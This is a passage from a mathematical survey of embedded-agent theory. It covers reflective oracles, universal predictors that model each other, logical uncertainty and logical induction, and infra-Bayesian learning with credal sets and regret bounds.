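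### Playing against an equal

Fallenstein and colleagues then build players for games. Suppose an agent has actions 0 and 1, and the machines $W(0)$ and $W(1)$ simulate what the world would do after each. Let $u$ be the agent's utility, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A machine $E$ runs both simulations and outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{u(W(1)) - u(W(0)) + 1}{2}.$$

The overall probability that $E$ outputs 1 is above one half exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility, so the agent queries the oracle about $(E, \tfrac12)$ and takes the action it returns. $W$ may contain other agents of the same kind, whose code queries the oracle about this one. This doesn't cause an infinite loop, because each agent makes only one query and acts on the answer.

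In matching pennies, let 1 stand for heads, and let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the probabilities that the first and second players choose heads. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, the first player's machine outputs 1 with probability $q_2$ and the second player's with probability $1 - q_1$. If $q_2$ were above one half, the first player would always choose heads, so the second would always choose tails and $q_2$ would be zero. A value of $q_2$ below one half leads to a similar contradiction, as does any $q_1$ other than one half, so both players must choose heads with probability one half.

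This is the game's *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player could gain by changing only their own. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players of this kind are always in a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium is produced by some reflective oracle. The players' programs do not determine which equilibrium they reach. If two drivers each have to choose a side of the road, "both left" and "both right" are both equilibria, and the oracle they share determines which sides they choose. The oracle can also determine the behavior of a single machine. If a machine queries the oracle about whether it outputs 1 with probability greater than one half, and then outputs 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no, it can output 1 with probability 0, one half or 1, depending on the oracle.

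The construction does not settle the argument about Newcomb's problem either, because the modeller has to supply $W(0)$ and $W(1)$. Fallenstein and colleagues define these by replacing only the agent's own action. This is the causal reading, so their agent takes both boxes.

### Universal predictors that can predict each other

Like AIXI, an agent that predicts with Solomonoff's mixture cannot appear in any of its own hypotheses. A stronger deterministic oracle does not solve this problem. It can compute the agent's predictions, but it cannot compute the mixture over all hypotheses that use the new oracle, as Kusum (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*.

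A reflective oracle closes the gap, partly by dealing with the missing weight in Solomonoff's mixture. For a machine that outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never stops, the oracle behaves as if the probability of 1 were some number between 0.3 and 0.5. In this way every machine yields a proper probability distribution over endless sequences. Machines with access to the oracle can calculate all of these distributions to any accuracy, and one of the distributions, $\xi$, dominates all the others:

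$$\xi(x) \geq 2^{-K(\nu)}\, \nu(x) \quad \text{for every } \nu \text{ in the class and every finite string } x.$$

So $\xi$ can learn to predict an agent that itself predicts with $\xi$. Realizability holds even when the environment contains other such agents.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, object that the oracle distributes the missing weight arbitrarily, without regard to simplicity. Their alternative, the *reflective universal inductor*, is a mixture $\rho$ of machines that consult an oracle about $\rho$ itself. Each question now has the form "does $\rho$ give the next bit $b$ a probability above $p$ after the history $h$?" They prove that a consistent oracle of this kind exists for every suitable prior, and that $\rho$'s predictions converge to the truth with probability one in any world that such a machine can generate. This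 approach leaves the missing weight unassigned, but each machine has to fix a limit on its number of questions before producing each bit, agents can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead, and every prior needs its own oracle. Meulemans and colleagues do not know whether a given prior determines $\rho$ uniquely.

These agents predict their own actions along with everything else, and they judge an action by conditioning on it. Two copies of one agent therefore cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, since each treats its own choice as evidence about the other's. Every finite history has positive weight because some machine prints it, so conditioning never divides by zero. The five-and-ten problem remains in the milder form it took for the agent with damaged circuits. The convergence theorem does not correct this, since it concerns only the history that actually occurs.

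Kusum shows that $\xi$ has an advantage over Solomonoff's original mixture even when no other agent is present. Suppose every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable pattern. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved that the original mixture may never learn this rule if someone uses the mixture's own predictions to choose the odd bits. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) applies this result to agents by treating the odd bits as actions and the even bits as observations, so the mixture can fail to learn an environment that just repeats each action.

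For $\xi$ the rule is learnable. The proof takes $\xi$'s own predictions, replaces them with certainty at the even bits and leaves them alone at the odd bits. The result is a new hypothesis that a machine can calculate with the oracle's help, so $\xi$ dominates it. The two hypotheses agree at every odd bit, so their total difference in surprise comes entirely from the even bits, and dominance bounds it. More generally, a rule can specify a lower and an upper limit for the probability of each next bit. If $d_t$ is the distance from $\xi$'s prediction to the permitted interval at time $t$, then

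$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^\infty d_t^2\right] \leq \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,(K + C),$$

where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest description of the limits and $C$ is a constant. This holds whatever process generates the bits, as long as it respects the limits. The bound has the same form as Solomonoff's, although the rule may leave most of the sequence open.

Kusum also proves that $\xi$ is calibrated on every sequence. If it keeps giving probabilities between 0.6 and 0.7, the proportion of ones on those occasions ends up in that range or arbitrarily close to it, provided predictions near the edges of the range count for less. Wyeth and Hutter call the version of AIXI that uses a reflective oracle an excellent approach to embeddedness, but see its assumption of unlimited computation as its serious limitation.

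### Fixed points and conditionals

Kakutani's theorem requires a form of continuity, which conditioning can destroy. In Rischel's example, a coin flip determines whether a point is drawn from a region or from the whole space. If the region is the interval from 0 to $\tfrac12$, the whole space is the interval from 0 to 1, and both draws are uniform, then the posterior probability $b$ of "region" is $\tfrac23$ for a point below $\tfrac12$ and 0 for a point above it.

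Now suppose a device moves the point to the position given by the agent's current belief. If $b = \tfrac23$, the agent sees the point at $\tfrac23$, outside the region, and changes its belief to 0. The point then moves to 0, and the belief returns to $\tfrac23$. The belief never settles, because the function from old belief to new belief has the same shape as $g$.

Conditionals are not fixed on null events, so in this example we can set the posterior for a point at exactly $\tfrac12$ to $\tfrac12$, which makes the belief $\tfrac12$ stable. But another device might move the point to $b + 0.2$. The posterior then jumps at $b = 0.3$, so a stable belief would need the posterior at $\tfrac12$ to be 0.3. No single conditional works for both devices. A reflective oracle avoids this problem because it can choose its random answer separately for each question.

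Rischel does not mention fixed points. There seems to be no published theorem that conditionals and fixed points exclude each other, and they coexist in FinStoch, where every stochastic matrix has a fixed distribution. But FinStoch has no distribution objects, so a belief there can't be the input to another map, which rules out the device in the example. The conflict appears in BorelStoch, which has both conditionals and distribution objects. In the category of compact Hausdorff spaces and continuous kernels, every continuous function from $PX$ to itself has a fixed point when $X$ is nonempty, but conditionals are missing.

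### A category of oracle machines

Nobody seems to have published a Markov category that contains a reflective oracle, but a simple one is easy to sketch. Fix a reflective oracle $O$. The objects are finite sets and the set of whole numbers, together with their products. The maps are the kernels that can be sampled by a machine that has access to $O$ and stops with probability one on every input. Running one machine after another gives composition. Copying and deleting are ordinary programs, and the deletion axiom holds because every machine stops with probability one.

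This category has some of the conditionals an agent needs. As in the previous section, a machine can condition on a value $x$ by rerunning the model until $x$ comes up. If $x$ has probability zero, the machine runs forever, so it does not define a map. The oracle fixes this by completing machines that do not stop, as it did for $\xi$. Completion works one bit at a time, so it gives a conditional whenever the unknown has finitely many possible values. The completed probabilities are arbitrary when $x$ has probability zero, which the definition of a conditional allows.

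Unlike BorelStoch, the category also contains a list of all its kernels from the whole numbers to $\{0,1\}$. If the machines are numbered and $E(i,n)$ is the completed output of machine $i$ on input $n$, restricted to 0 or 1, then every such kernel is a row of $E$. Lawvere's theorem then implies that the category has no distribution object for $\{0,1\}$. If it had one, the object would be a countable set of codes, one for each available probability, and every kernel to $\{0,1\}$ would correspond to exactly one deterministic map to codes. The table $E$ would then become a deterministic table of codes containing every deterministic map from whole numbers to codes. By the theorem, every map from codes to codes would have a fixed point. But a program that sends one chosen code to a second one, and all the others to the first, has no fixed point.

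| Setting | Conditionals | Beliefs as values | List of all predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BorelStoch | yes | yes | no |
| Compact Hausdorff spaces, continuous kernels | no | yes | no |
| Machines with a reflective oracle, discrete data | if the unknown has finitely many values | no | yes |

An agent in the last row can still approximate any probability as closely as it likes by asking the oracle about different thresholds. But it can't name each probability by a single code. If it could, it would be able to tell a prediction of exactly one half from all others and act against it. The sketch also leaves out infinite sequences, so it includes only $\xi$'s predictions after finite histories. Adding the space of infinite binary sequences would make $\xi$ a state, but the agent might then meet the obstacle from the previous section, where no program could calculate the posterior after an exact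 reading. Nobody seems to have checked whether the construction by Ackerman and colleagues still works when the programs can consult a reflective oracle.

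## Probabilities for unproved mathematical statements

The agents in the previous section had unlimited computing time, so they could carry out any calculation that finishes. A real agent often has to guess the result instead. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives the example of the $10^{100}$th digit of pi. Most people would assign a probability of about 1/10 to its being a 7, although the digit is not random and, when Yuan wrote, nobody had proved that the ten digits occur equally often in the long run. This is *logical uncertainty*, which an agent can reduce by thinking, without observing anything new. Logical uncertainty also matters when agents deal with each other. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, considers a program that can read another program's source code but has not yet proved what the other will do. It still has to judge how likely the other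 is to cooperate.

Ordinary probability theory rules out the answer 1/10. If $A$ implies $B$, then $B$ must be at least as probable as $A$. Every statement implies every mathematical truth, so if the digit is in fact a 7, "$1+1=2$" implies that it is. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) conclude in *Logical Induction* that a perfect Bayesian must then be at least as sure of the digit as of $1+1=2$. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument gives probability zero to the statement that it is.

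### Coherent assignments

Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard list of axioms for the whole numbers. A *coherent assignment* for PA gives each sentence $\varphi$ of arithmetic a number $P(\varphi)$ between 0 and 1, subject to three rules:

- $P(\top) = 1$, where $\top$ is a trivially true sentence;
- if PA proves that two sentences are equivalent, they have the same probability;
- $P(\varphi) = P(\varphi \wedge \psi) + P(\varphi \wedge \neg\psi)$ for all $\varphi$ and $\psi$.

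Setting $\varphi = \top$ in the third rule gives $P(\psi) + P(\neg\psi) = 1$. Every theorem is provably equivalent to $\top$, so it has probability 1 however long its shortest proof is. Philosophers call this *logical omniscience*. PA can prove the result of any calculation that finishes, so a coherent assignment gives "the digit is a 7" probability 0 or 1.

Haim Gaifman proved a theorem in 1964 that identifies what a coherent agent can still be uncertain about. A *model* of PA is any structure in which the axioms hold. The ordinary whole numbers are one model, but there are also non-standard models, which contain extra elements larger than every ordinary number. According to the theorem, an assignment is coherent if and only if there is a probability measure $\mu$ on models with

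$$P(\varphi) = \mu(\text{models in which } \varphi \text{ is true}).$$

Every such measure clearly gives a coherent assignment. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove the converse, that every coherent assignment comes from such a measure. Their proof, which follows, treats two models as the same if the same sentences are true in both.

1. Give the set of models in which $\varphi$ is true the weight $P(\varphi)$. The rules for $P$ make these weights additive.
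2. To extend the weights to a measure, one has to show that if a shrinking sequence of these sets has nothing in common, the weights tend to zero.
3. If the sets have nothing in common, no model satisfies all the corresponding sentences. A proof of a contradiction uses only finitely many premises, so finitely many of the sentences already contradict each other. The weights are therefore exactly zero from some point on.

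A coherent agent can thus be unsure which model is right. For example, PA neither proves nor refutes its own consistency (assuming it is consistent), so an agent may give "PA is consistent" a probability of 0.9. If it later accepts the sentence, it drops the models in which the sentence is false. All models agree about the $10^{100}$th digit of pi, so uncertainty about which model is right can't account for uncertainty about that digit.

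### Sentences as a Boolean algebra

Gaifman's theorem fits into a Markov category, although this connection is an inference, not a published result. Moss and Staton also describe their category of Stone spaces using *Boolean algebras*, which are collections of propositions with operations for "and", "or" and "not". In this description, a state on a Boolean algebra gives each element a number between 0 and 1. The always-true proposition $\top$ gets 1, and if two elements exclude each other, the number for "one or the other" is the sum of their numbers.

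The sentences of arithmetic form a Boolean algebra when provably equivalent sentences are counted as one element. A state on this algebra is a coherent assignment of probabilities to sentences. A point of its Stone space is a complete theory, which is a consistent way of settling every sentence. Moss and Staton note that the states on a Boolean algebra correspond to the probability measures on its Stone space, and for this algebra the correspondence is Gaifman's theorem. A deterministic state gives every sentence probability 0 or 1, so it amounts to a single complete theory.

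This category has conditionals for finite observations, and a sentence has only two possible truth values, so learning a sentence is also a conditional in this category. An agent that learns $\psi$ changes its probability for $\varphi$ from $P(\varphi)$ to $P(\varphi \wedge \psi)/P(\psi)$.

But a state on the algebra can't represent the agent's uncertainty about the digit. PA either proves or refutes "the digit is a 7", so this sentence is the same element of the algebra as $\top$ or $\bot$. Every state therefore gives it probability 1 or 0 rather than 1/10. Choosing a different prior can't solve the problem, because all the priors are defined on this algebra.

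### Which assignments a program can compute

Even an agent that wanted only coherent beliefs could not calculate them. Mercier and colleagues start from two conditions that the philosopher Hilary Putnam set for a theory of inductive reasoning. The theory's language should be rich enough for scientific hypotheses, and its probabilities should be accessible. They take the first condition to mean that the language should contain arithmetic, and the second to mean that, ideally, a program should be able to compute the probabilities.

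Mercier and colleagues first examine a framework that Gaifman and Marc Snir published in 1982, which adds empirical predicates to the language of arithmetic. All its models have the ordinary whole numbers as their domain, so every truth of arithmetic has probability 1, whether or not anyone can prove it. No formula of arithmetic can define such an assignment, because it would then be possible to define the set of true arithmetic sentences, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. Gaifman and Snir knew this, and suggested requiring definability only for the probabilities of empirical sentences that apply the new predicates to particular numbers and contain no quantifiers. Mercier and colleagues object that this leaves out the arithmetic that the language was meant to include.

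They trace the difficulty to the *Gaifman condition*:

$$P(\exists x\, \psi(x)) = \lim_{n \to \infty} P(\psi(0) \vee \psi(1) \vee \dots \vee \psi(n)).$$

This condition seems desirable for an agent that learns from examples, because it implies that the agent's confidence in a true general law approaches certainty as it checks more and more instances. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) builds a theory of probability for higher-order logic in which the condition is central. Mercier and colleagues show that the condition holds automatically when all models share one domain of named objects.

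They then prove that a coherent assignment for PA that satisfies the condition must give probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one, so an agent with such an assignment has nothing left to learn about arithmetic. (The printed theorem has a product where it needs a sum.) The proof starts with a property that a program can check for any given number. If some number has it, PA proves that one does, so the existence claim has probability 1. If none does, PA refutes every instance, so each finite disjunction of instances has probability 0, and by the Gaifman condition the existence claim does too. The same reasoning, applied one quantifier at a time, extends the result to sentences with more quantifiers.

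Without the fixed domain and the Gaifman condition, only the three coherence rules remain, and definable assignments exist. One can be built by going through a list of all sentences and accepting each one unless it contradicts PA together with the sentences already accepted. This produces a complete theory, which gives every sentence probability 0 or 1. Conditioning cannot change such an assignment, so Mercier and colleagues mix several of them, each built from different assumptions about the empirical predicates. The result is limit computable in the same sense as some reflective oracles, meaning that a program's estimates converge, but without any indication of how close they are.

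No coherent assignment for PA is computable, however. Suppose a program could approximate $P$ to any precision. It could then go through the sentences one by one, choosing each sentence or its negation so that all the choices so far have positive joint probability. At least one of the two options works, and the program can find it by approximating both probabilities until one is clearly above zero. The choices would form a computable, complete and consistent theory containing PA, which contradicts Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. The argument uses only lower bounds on probabilities, so a program cannot even approximate a coherent assignment from below. Approximation from above fails too, because an upper bound on $P(\neg\varphi)$ gives a lower bound on $P(\varphi)$.

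Mercier and colleagues consider limit computability useless to a finite agent because the agent never learns how wrong its current probability might be. They suggest weakening the coherence requirement by using "impossible worlds", sets of sentences that may contradict each other. An agent would then have to be certain of $B$ only after learning both $A$ and "$A$ implies $B$". They also note that real science needs languages richer than arithmetic, which would probably make computable probabilities even harder to find. They do not know how to define a computable probability function that learns logically. Their paper does not discuss logical induction, which had offered one answer ten years earlier.

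### Conditioning on theorems as they are proved

A simple version of the impossible-worlds idea also fits into Moss and Staton's category, though this too is an inference. It uses a larger algebra, in which sentences are related only by the propositional rules for "and", "or" and "not". Every equation and every sentence that begins with a quantifier is an independent unit. A state on this algebra is a probability measure on *propositionally consistent worlds*, which are assignments of "true" and "false" that respect the three connectives and nothing else. In some of these worlds the $10^{100}$th digit of pi is a 7 and in others it isn't, so a state can give that sentence probability 1/10. Whenever the agent proves a theorem, it conditions on that theorem. Each theorem has two possible truth values, so every update is a conditional in the synthetic sense.

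How much the agent learns depends on its prior. If it treats the digits as independent, proving what a million of them are doesn't change its probabilities for the next one. A better prior treats the digits as draws from Pólya's urn, starting with one ball for each digit from 0 to 9. The first 1,000 decimal digits of pi include 95 sevens, so an agent that has proved this gives a distant digit a probability of $96/1010$, or about 0.095, of being a 7. But someone had to build in the assumption that the order of the digits doesn't matter, and this prior would be of no use for learning other regularities in mathematics.

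Garrabrant and colleagues explain why it fails to use Solomonoff's universal mixture $M$ as a prior over sequences of truth values and condition it on more axioms of PA each day. Under $M$, the probability of the first $n$ axioms together must tend to zero as $n$ grows. Otherwise a machine that reads coin tosses would have a positive probability of printing a complete extension of PA, which is impossible.

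The failure extends to every computable prior $P$ on these worlds. By the dominance inequality for $M$, there is a constant $w > 0$ with

$$P(\text{first } n \text{ axioms}) \leq \frac{1}{w}\, M(\text{first } n \text{ axioms}) \to 0.$$

On any given day the agent may well be conditioning on an event of positive probability, but in the limit it conditions on an event of probability 0. Its prior therefore does not determine what it should believe given all the axioms, and its daily beliefs are not guaranteed to converge. The agent is also still omniscient about propositional logic, since it must give probability 1 to every tautology, however long.

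### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

Logical induction doesn't require an agent's probabilities to be coherent on any particular day. The traditional argument for coherence is that a bookmaker can offer an incoherent agent a set of bets that it will accept and that together guarantee it a loss. This standard is too strict for mathematics, since a bookmaker who knows a single theorem that the agent doesn't know can win such bets. Garrabrant and colleagues instead require only that no efficient bookmaker can make unlimited profits at limited risk.

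1. A *deductive process* publishes a growing list of theorems. For example, the list $D_n$ on day $n$ might contain every theorem that PA can prove in at most $n$ characters.
2. On each day the agent sets a price $P_n(\varphi)$ between 0 and 1 dollar for every sentence. A share in $\varphi$ is worth a dollar if $\varphi$ is true and nothing if it is false, and the agent must buy or sell at its own prices.
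3. A *trader* is a program that produces its strategy for day $n$ in a time polynomial in $n$. The number of shares it orders may depend on the prices so far, but only continuously.
4. A world is *plausible* on day $n$ if it is propositionally consistent and everything in $D_n$ is true in it. The trader's holdings have a value in each plausible world.
5. The trader *exploits* the agent if these values, over all days and all plausible worlds, have a lower bound but no upper bound.

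A *logical inductor* is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits. Suppose an agent always prices "$1+1=2$" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the statement is proved on day $t$, the trader has risked at most $t/2$ dollars. From then on, each share is worth a dollar in every plausible world, so the trader's profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will prove. Suppose PA proves "$\varphi$ or $\psi$" but neither sentence alone. A trader that buys ten shares of $\varphi$ at 20 cents and ten of $\psi$ at 30 cents pays 5 dollars. Once "$\varphi$ or $\psi$" is on the list, the shares are worth at least 10 dollars in every plausible world. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that a market that paid only when a proof appeared would measure whether sentences are provable.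 Logical induction uses plausible worlds to value shares, so it can also give sensible prices to unprovable sentences.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their algorithm simulates more and more traders, keeps each within a budget and combines them into one large trader. It then looks for prices at which the large trader has nothing to gain. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist if the trader's orders vary continuously with the prices.

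Many properties follow from the criterion, and most of the proofs describe a trader that would profit if the property failed. Every price converges, because a trader could otherwise buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices $P_\infty$ form a coherent assignment. For example, if a theorem's price settled at 90 cents, a trader could buy a share every day after the theorem was published and gain ten cents each time.

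The market also learns patterns before the proofs are found. Suppose a slow program always returns 0, 1 or 2, and PA can prove this for each input by tracing the computation but cannot prove it in general. On day $n$ the market's price for "the program returns 0, 1 or 2 on input $n$" approaches one dollar as $n$ grows, even if the program takes far longer than $n$ days to finish. For large $n$, the prices of the three separate answers add up to nearly a dollar, although they may not show which answer is right.

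For digits of pi, let $\varphi_n$ be the sentence that the digit at place $\mathrm{Ack}(n,n)$ is a 7, where $\mathrm{Ack}$ is the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. Assume that sevens make up a tenth of these digits, and that no efficient method using the market's prices can single out a subsequence where they are more or less common. Then

$$P_n(\varphi_n) \to \tfrac{1}{10}.$$

If the market kept charging 15 cents for these shares, a trader could sell them and gain about five cents a share on average.

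This justifies the agent's probability of 1/10 for late members of a sequence, but not for any one digit on any one day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that replacing all of a logical inductor's prices on day 23 with zero still leaves a logical inductor. They have only poor bounds on how long the learning takes, and they call the algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical. The algorithm also can't choose to focus its computation on a question whose answer the agent needs.

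The limit $P_\infty$ is coherent, so by the 2026 theorem no program can compute it. But a program can compute each day's prices, so $P_\infty$ is limit computable, which is the best the theorem allows. $P_\infty$ also violates the Gaifman condition. For any computable function $f$, the price on day $n$ of "PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most $f(n)$ symbols" tends to 1, but the limiting price of "PA is consistent" stays strictly between 0 and 1. Some such violation is unavoidable, because Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed in 2013 that no computable process can approximate an assignment that satisfies the Gaifman condition and a weak form of coherence and never gives an undecidable sentence probability 0 or 1.

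### Whether the price updates are conditionals

A Markov category can represent the limit of a logical inductor, $P_\infty$, as a state on the algebra of sentences modulo provable equivalence. No computable prior can give positive probability to all the axioms of PA together. But Garrabrant and colleagues prove that $P_\infty$ does, even if the logical inductor starts without those axioms, provided they are consistent.

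The daily prices are generally not a state, even on the larger algebra of sentences related only by propositional logic. On day 17, for example, the prices might not yet follow the rule for "and", so that $\varphi \wedge \psi$ costs 12 cents and $\psi$ costs 1 cent. The conditional probability of $\varphi$ given $\psi$ would then be 12, so Garrabrant and colleagues cap such ratios at 1.

Nor are the daily updates conditionals, because incoherent prices don't provide a joint state to take a conditional of. One might still hope that when a theorem $\theta$ appears, the new prices satisfy

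$$P_{n+1}(\varphi) = \frac{P_n(\varphi \wedge \theta)}{P_n(\theta)}.$$

The criterion cannot guarantee this for any particular day, because that day's prices could be changed without violating it. Prices can also move when no relevant theorem has appeared, because the traders have had more time to calculate.

Two properties of conditionals do hold in the limit. For a fixed sentence $\psi$, the capped ratios, used as prices, form a logical inductor for PA with $\psi$ as an extra axiom. If $\psi$ is consistent with PA, these prices converge to $P_\infty(\varphi \wedge \psi)/P_\infty(\psi)$, which is a true conditional in Moss and Staton's category. A logical inductor's current price also approaches its current expectation of its later price. This corresponds to the rule that posteriors average to the prior, which the first section used to check the medical test.

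One could put the market into BorelStoch as a program, with price lists as values and the pricing rule as a deterministic map, but nothing in the category would connect a price with the truth of a sentence. A freely generated category, in which maps record the boxes they were built from, could at least distinguish the program that calculates the digit from the constant "7". The agent's uncertainty would then be about whether two maps are equal, but the axioms don't assign probabilities to equations between maps. A limited search found no published synthetic account of logical uncertainty.

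### Sentences about their own probability

An agent that reasons about arithmetic can reason about its own probabilities, since sentences of arithmetic can describe programs and their outputs. Gödel's technique for self-reference lets us construct a sentence $\chi$ that is true exactly when the agent gives $\chi$ a probability below 0.8. If the agent knows its own probabilities exactly, it cannot be coherent. If it gave $\chi$ a probability below 0.8, $\chi$ would be true, and the agent would know this and have to give it probability 1. If it gave $\chi$ a probability of 0.8 or more, $\chi$ would be false, and the agent would have to give it probability 0.

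Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Barász found a way out in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). They add a symbol $\mathbb{P}$ to the language to stand for the agent's own probabilities, and require only a *reflection principle*. For every sentence $\varphi$ and all fractions $a < b$,

$$a < P(\varphi) < b \;\Rightarrow\; P\big(a < \mathbb{P}(\varphi) < b\big) = 1.$$

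The agent then knows its probabilities to any finite accuracy, but not exactly. For the sentence above, the principle implies $P(\chi) = 0.8$, since any higher or lower value leads to the same contradiction as before. The agent is certain that $\mathbb{P}(\chi)$ is arbitrarily close to 0.8, and assigns an 80% probability to it being slightly below 0.8. This is possible because coherent beliefs are measures on models, and in a non-standard model $\mathbb{P}(\chi)$ can differ infinitesimally from 0.8.

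Christiano and colleagues prove that for every consistent theory in the original language, some coherent assignment satisfies the reflection principle. Like the existence proof for reflective oracles, theirs uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. If one reads "true" as "has probability 1", the language comes close to defining its own truth, which Tarski showed it cannot do exactly. In terms of Markov categories, one can infer that $\mathbb{P}(\varphi)$ is almost surely equal to the constant $P(\varphi)$, up to infinitesimal differences. But because these assignments are coherent, an agent that had one would be logically omniscient, and if its theory includes PA, no program could compute its beliefs.

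Logical inductors achieve something similar with computable prices. Let $\chi_n$ be true exactly when its own price on day $n$ is below 80 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that this price approaches 80 cents as $n$ grows. If it were clearly lower, a share of $\chi_n$ would be worth a dollar and traders would buy. If it were clearly higher, the share would be worth nothing and they would sell. The price gets so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side it is on, and a price below 80 cents looks 80% likely.

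A logical inductor also learns to trust its later prices, except on some sentences that refer to their own prices. Suppose $\chi'_n$ is true exactly when its price on some later day is below 50 cents. The inductor gives $\chi'_n$ a probability near 0 conditional on that later price being exactly 50 cents, but about one half conditional only on the price being extremely close to 50 cents.

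## An environment outside every hypothesis

An agent can reduce its uncertainty about mathematics by calculating for longer, but this doesn't help if all its hypotheses about the world are false. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, argue that agents in the physical world should expect this. The world is computationally far more complex than the agent, so any class of hypotheses that included an exact description of it would be too large to work with. Appel and Kosoy instead use hypotheses that describe only part of how the world behaves. Each one gives a set of probability distributions, where an ordinary hypothesis gives a single distribution.

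### Credal sets

A *credal set* is a closed convex set of probability distributions. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) motivates credal sets with Daniel Ellsberg's puzzle. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix of red and black. People usually pay less for a $100 bet on the unknown urn than for one on the known urn, whichever colour they bet on. No single distribution explains this. If red has probability $p$ in the unknown urn, the bet on red is worth $100p$ dollars and the bet on black $100(1-p)$, so at least one of them is worth $50 or more, and a bet on the known urn is worth exactly $50.

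Now suppose the agent believes only that the probability of red is between 0.4 and 0.6, and values a bet $f$ by its *worst-case expectation* over its credal set $K$:

$$\mathbb{E}_K[f] = \min_{p \in K} \mathbb{E}_p[f].$$

Both bets on the unknown urn are then worth $40. The agent chooses the action with the highest worst-case expectation. Requiring the set to be convex doesn't change the agent's choices, because adding mixtures of distributions never lowers the minimum expectation.

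Under this rule, an agent can gain by tossing a coin, which never happens with a single distribution. If it wins $100 for correctly guessing the colour of the ball, either guess is worth $40. If it picks its guess by tossing a fair coin, it wins with probability one half whatever the urn contains, so the gamble is worth $50. This assumes that nobody refills the urn after seeing the coin.

### Learning from incomplete hypotheses

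*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Kosoy and Appel have developed since 2020, is a theory of learning whose hypotheses are built from credal sets. In the simplest case, a hypothesis $M$ gives each action $a$ a credal set $M(a)$ of distributions over outcomes. A more general form gives a credal set to the agent's whole policy, which allows for predictors like the one in Newcomb's problem. The hypothesis is true if the actual distribution of outcomes lies in $M(a)$ in every round and for every action. The distribution can change from round to round and depend on everything that has happened so far, as long as it stays within these sets. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and some are more informative than others.

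Kosoy gives the example of an algorithm that sets a city's traffic lights each day. Residents of one neighbourhood drive either to the beach or to the cinema. Their expected total number of trips is constant, but the split between the two depends on the weather, the films and perhaps the lights themselves. A hypothesis fixes the expected total and leaves the split open. Its credal sets contain every distribution with that expected total, so the algorithm doesn't have to predict the weather.

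Each action has a worst-case expected reward under $M$. Let $v(M)$ be the highest of these. The agent's *regret* over $T$ rounds is the largest amount by which its expected total reward can fall short of $T \cdot v(M)$ when nature keeps to $M$. In the traffic example, Kosoy's algorithm has a regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per day tends to zero as $T$ grows.

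Appel and Kosoy build a more general algorithm on top of a forecaster, whose guarantee one can state exactly. Let there be finitely many outcomes $o$ and a finite class $\mathcal{H}$ of hypotheses. In round $t$ the forecaster gives a single distribution $P_t(a)$ for the outcome of each action, and the agent draws its action from a distribution $\pi_t$. The distance from a forecast $p$ to a credal set $K$ is given by

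$$D^2(p, K) = \min_{q \in K} \tfrac12 \sum_o \left(\sqrt{p(o)} - \sqrt{q(o)}\right)^2,$$

which is 0 if $p$ is in $K$ and never exceeds 1. Then for every true $M$ in $\mathcal{H}$, every $T$ and every $\delta$ between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_t}\!\left[D^2\big(P_t(a), M(a)\big)\right] \leq \ln\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta},$$

however the agent picks its actions.

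The right side does not grow with $T$. Each hypothesis starts with weight $w = 1/(2|\mathcal{H}|)$, so the bound equals $\ln(1/w) + \ln(1/\delta)$. Solomonoff's bound depends on $w$ in the same way, but its $w$ is the weight of the true distribution, which no hypothesis needs to specify here.

The earlier sequence, in which every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, can be read as a series of pairs, with each pair as one outcome. Suppose one hypothesis is the set of all distributions over 00 and 11, which is true whatever produces the odd bits. A forecast that gives 01 and 10 a total probability of $\varepsilon$ has a squared distance of $1 - \sqrt{1-\varepsilon}$ from this set, which is at least $\varepsilon/2$. With 1,000 hypotheses and $\delta = 0.01$, the bound on the total squared distance is about 12.2. The probabilities the forecaster gives to 01 and 10 therefore add up to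 less than 25 over any number of rounds. Kusum's predictor also learns this rule, but it needs an uncomputable oracle, whereas this forecaster is an ordinary program.

Like a logical inductor, the forecaster works as a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, and the forecaster sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If a hypothesis is true, its bettor reliably profits whenever the forecast is outside the hypothesis's credal set. That bettor's wealth cannot exceed the total, so the forecasts cannot stay outside the set for long.

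However, a forecast can be close to a true credal set and still lead to bad decisions. Suppose a true hypothesis guarantees an average reward of at least 0.7 from some action, the action yields 0.8 on average, and the forecaster keeps predicting 0.9. The forecast is always inside the credal set but too optimistic. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, which profits when rewards fall short of the forecast. With this addition, they get regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, in robust versions of standard reinforcement-learning problems with finitely many states. Their algorithm for these problems is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can achieve such a bound.

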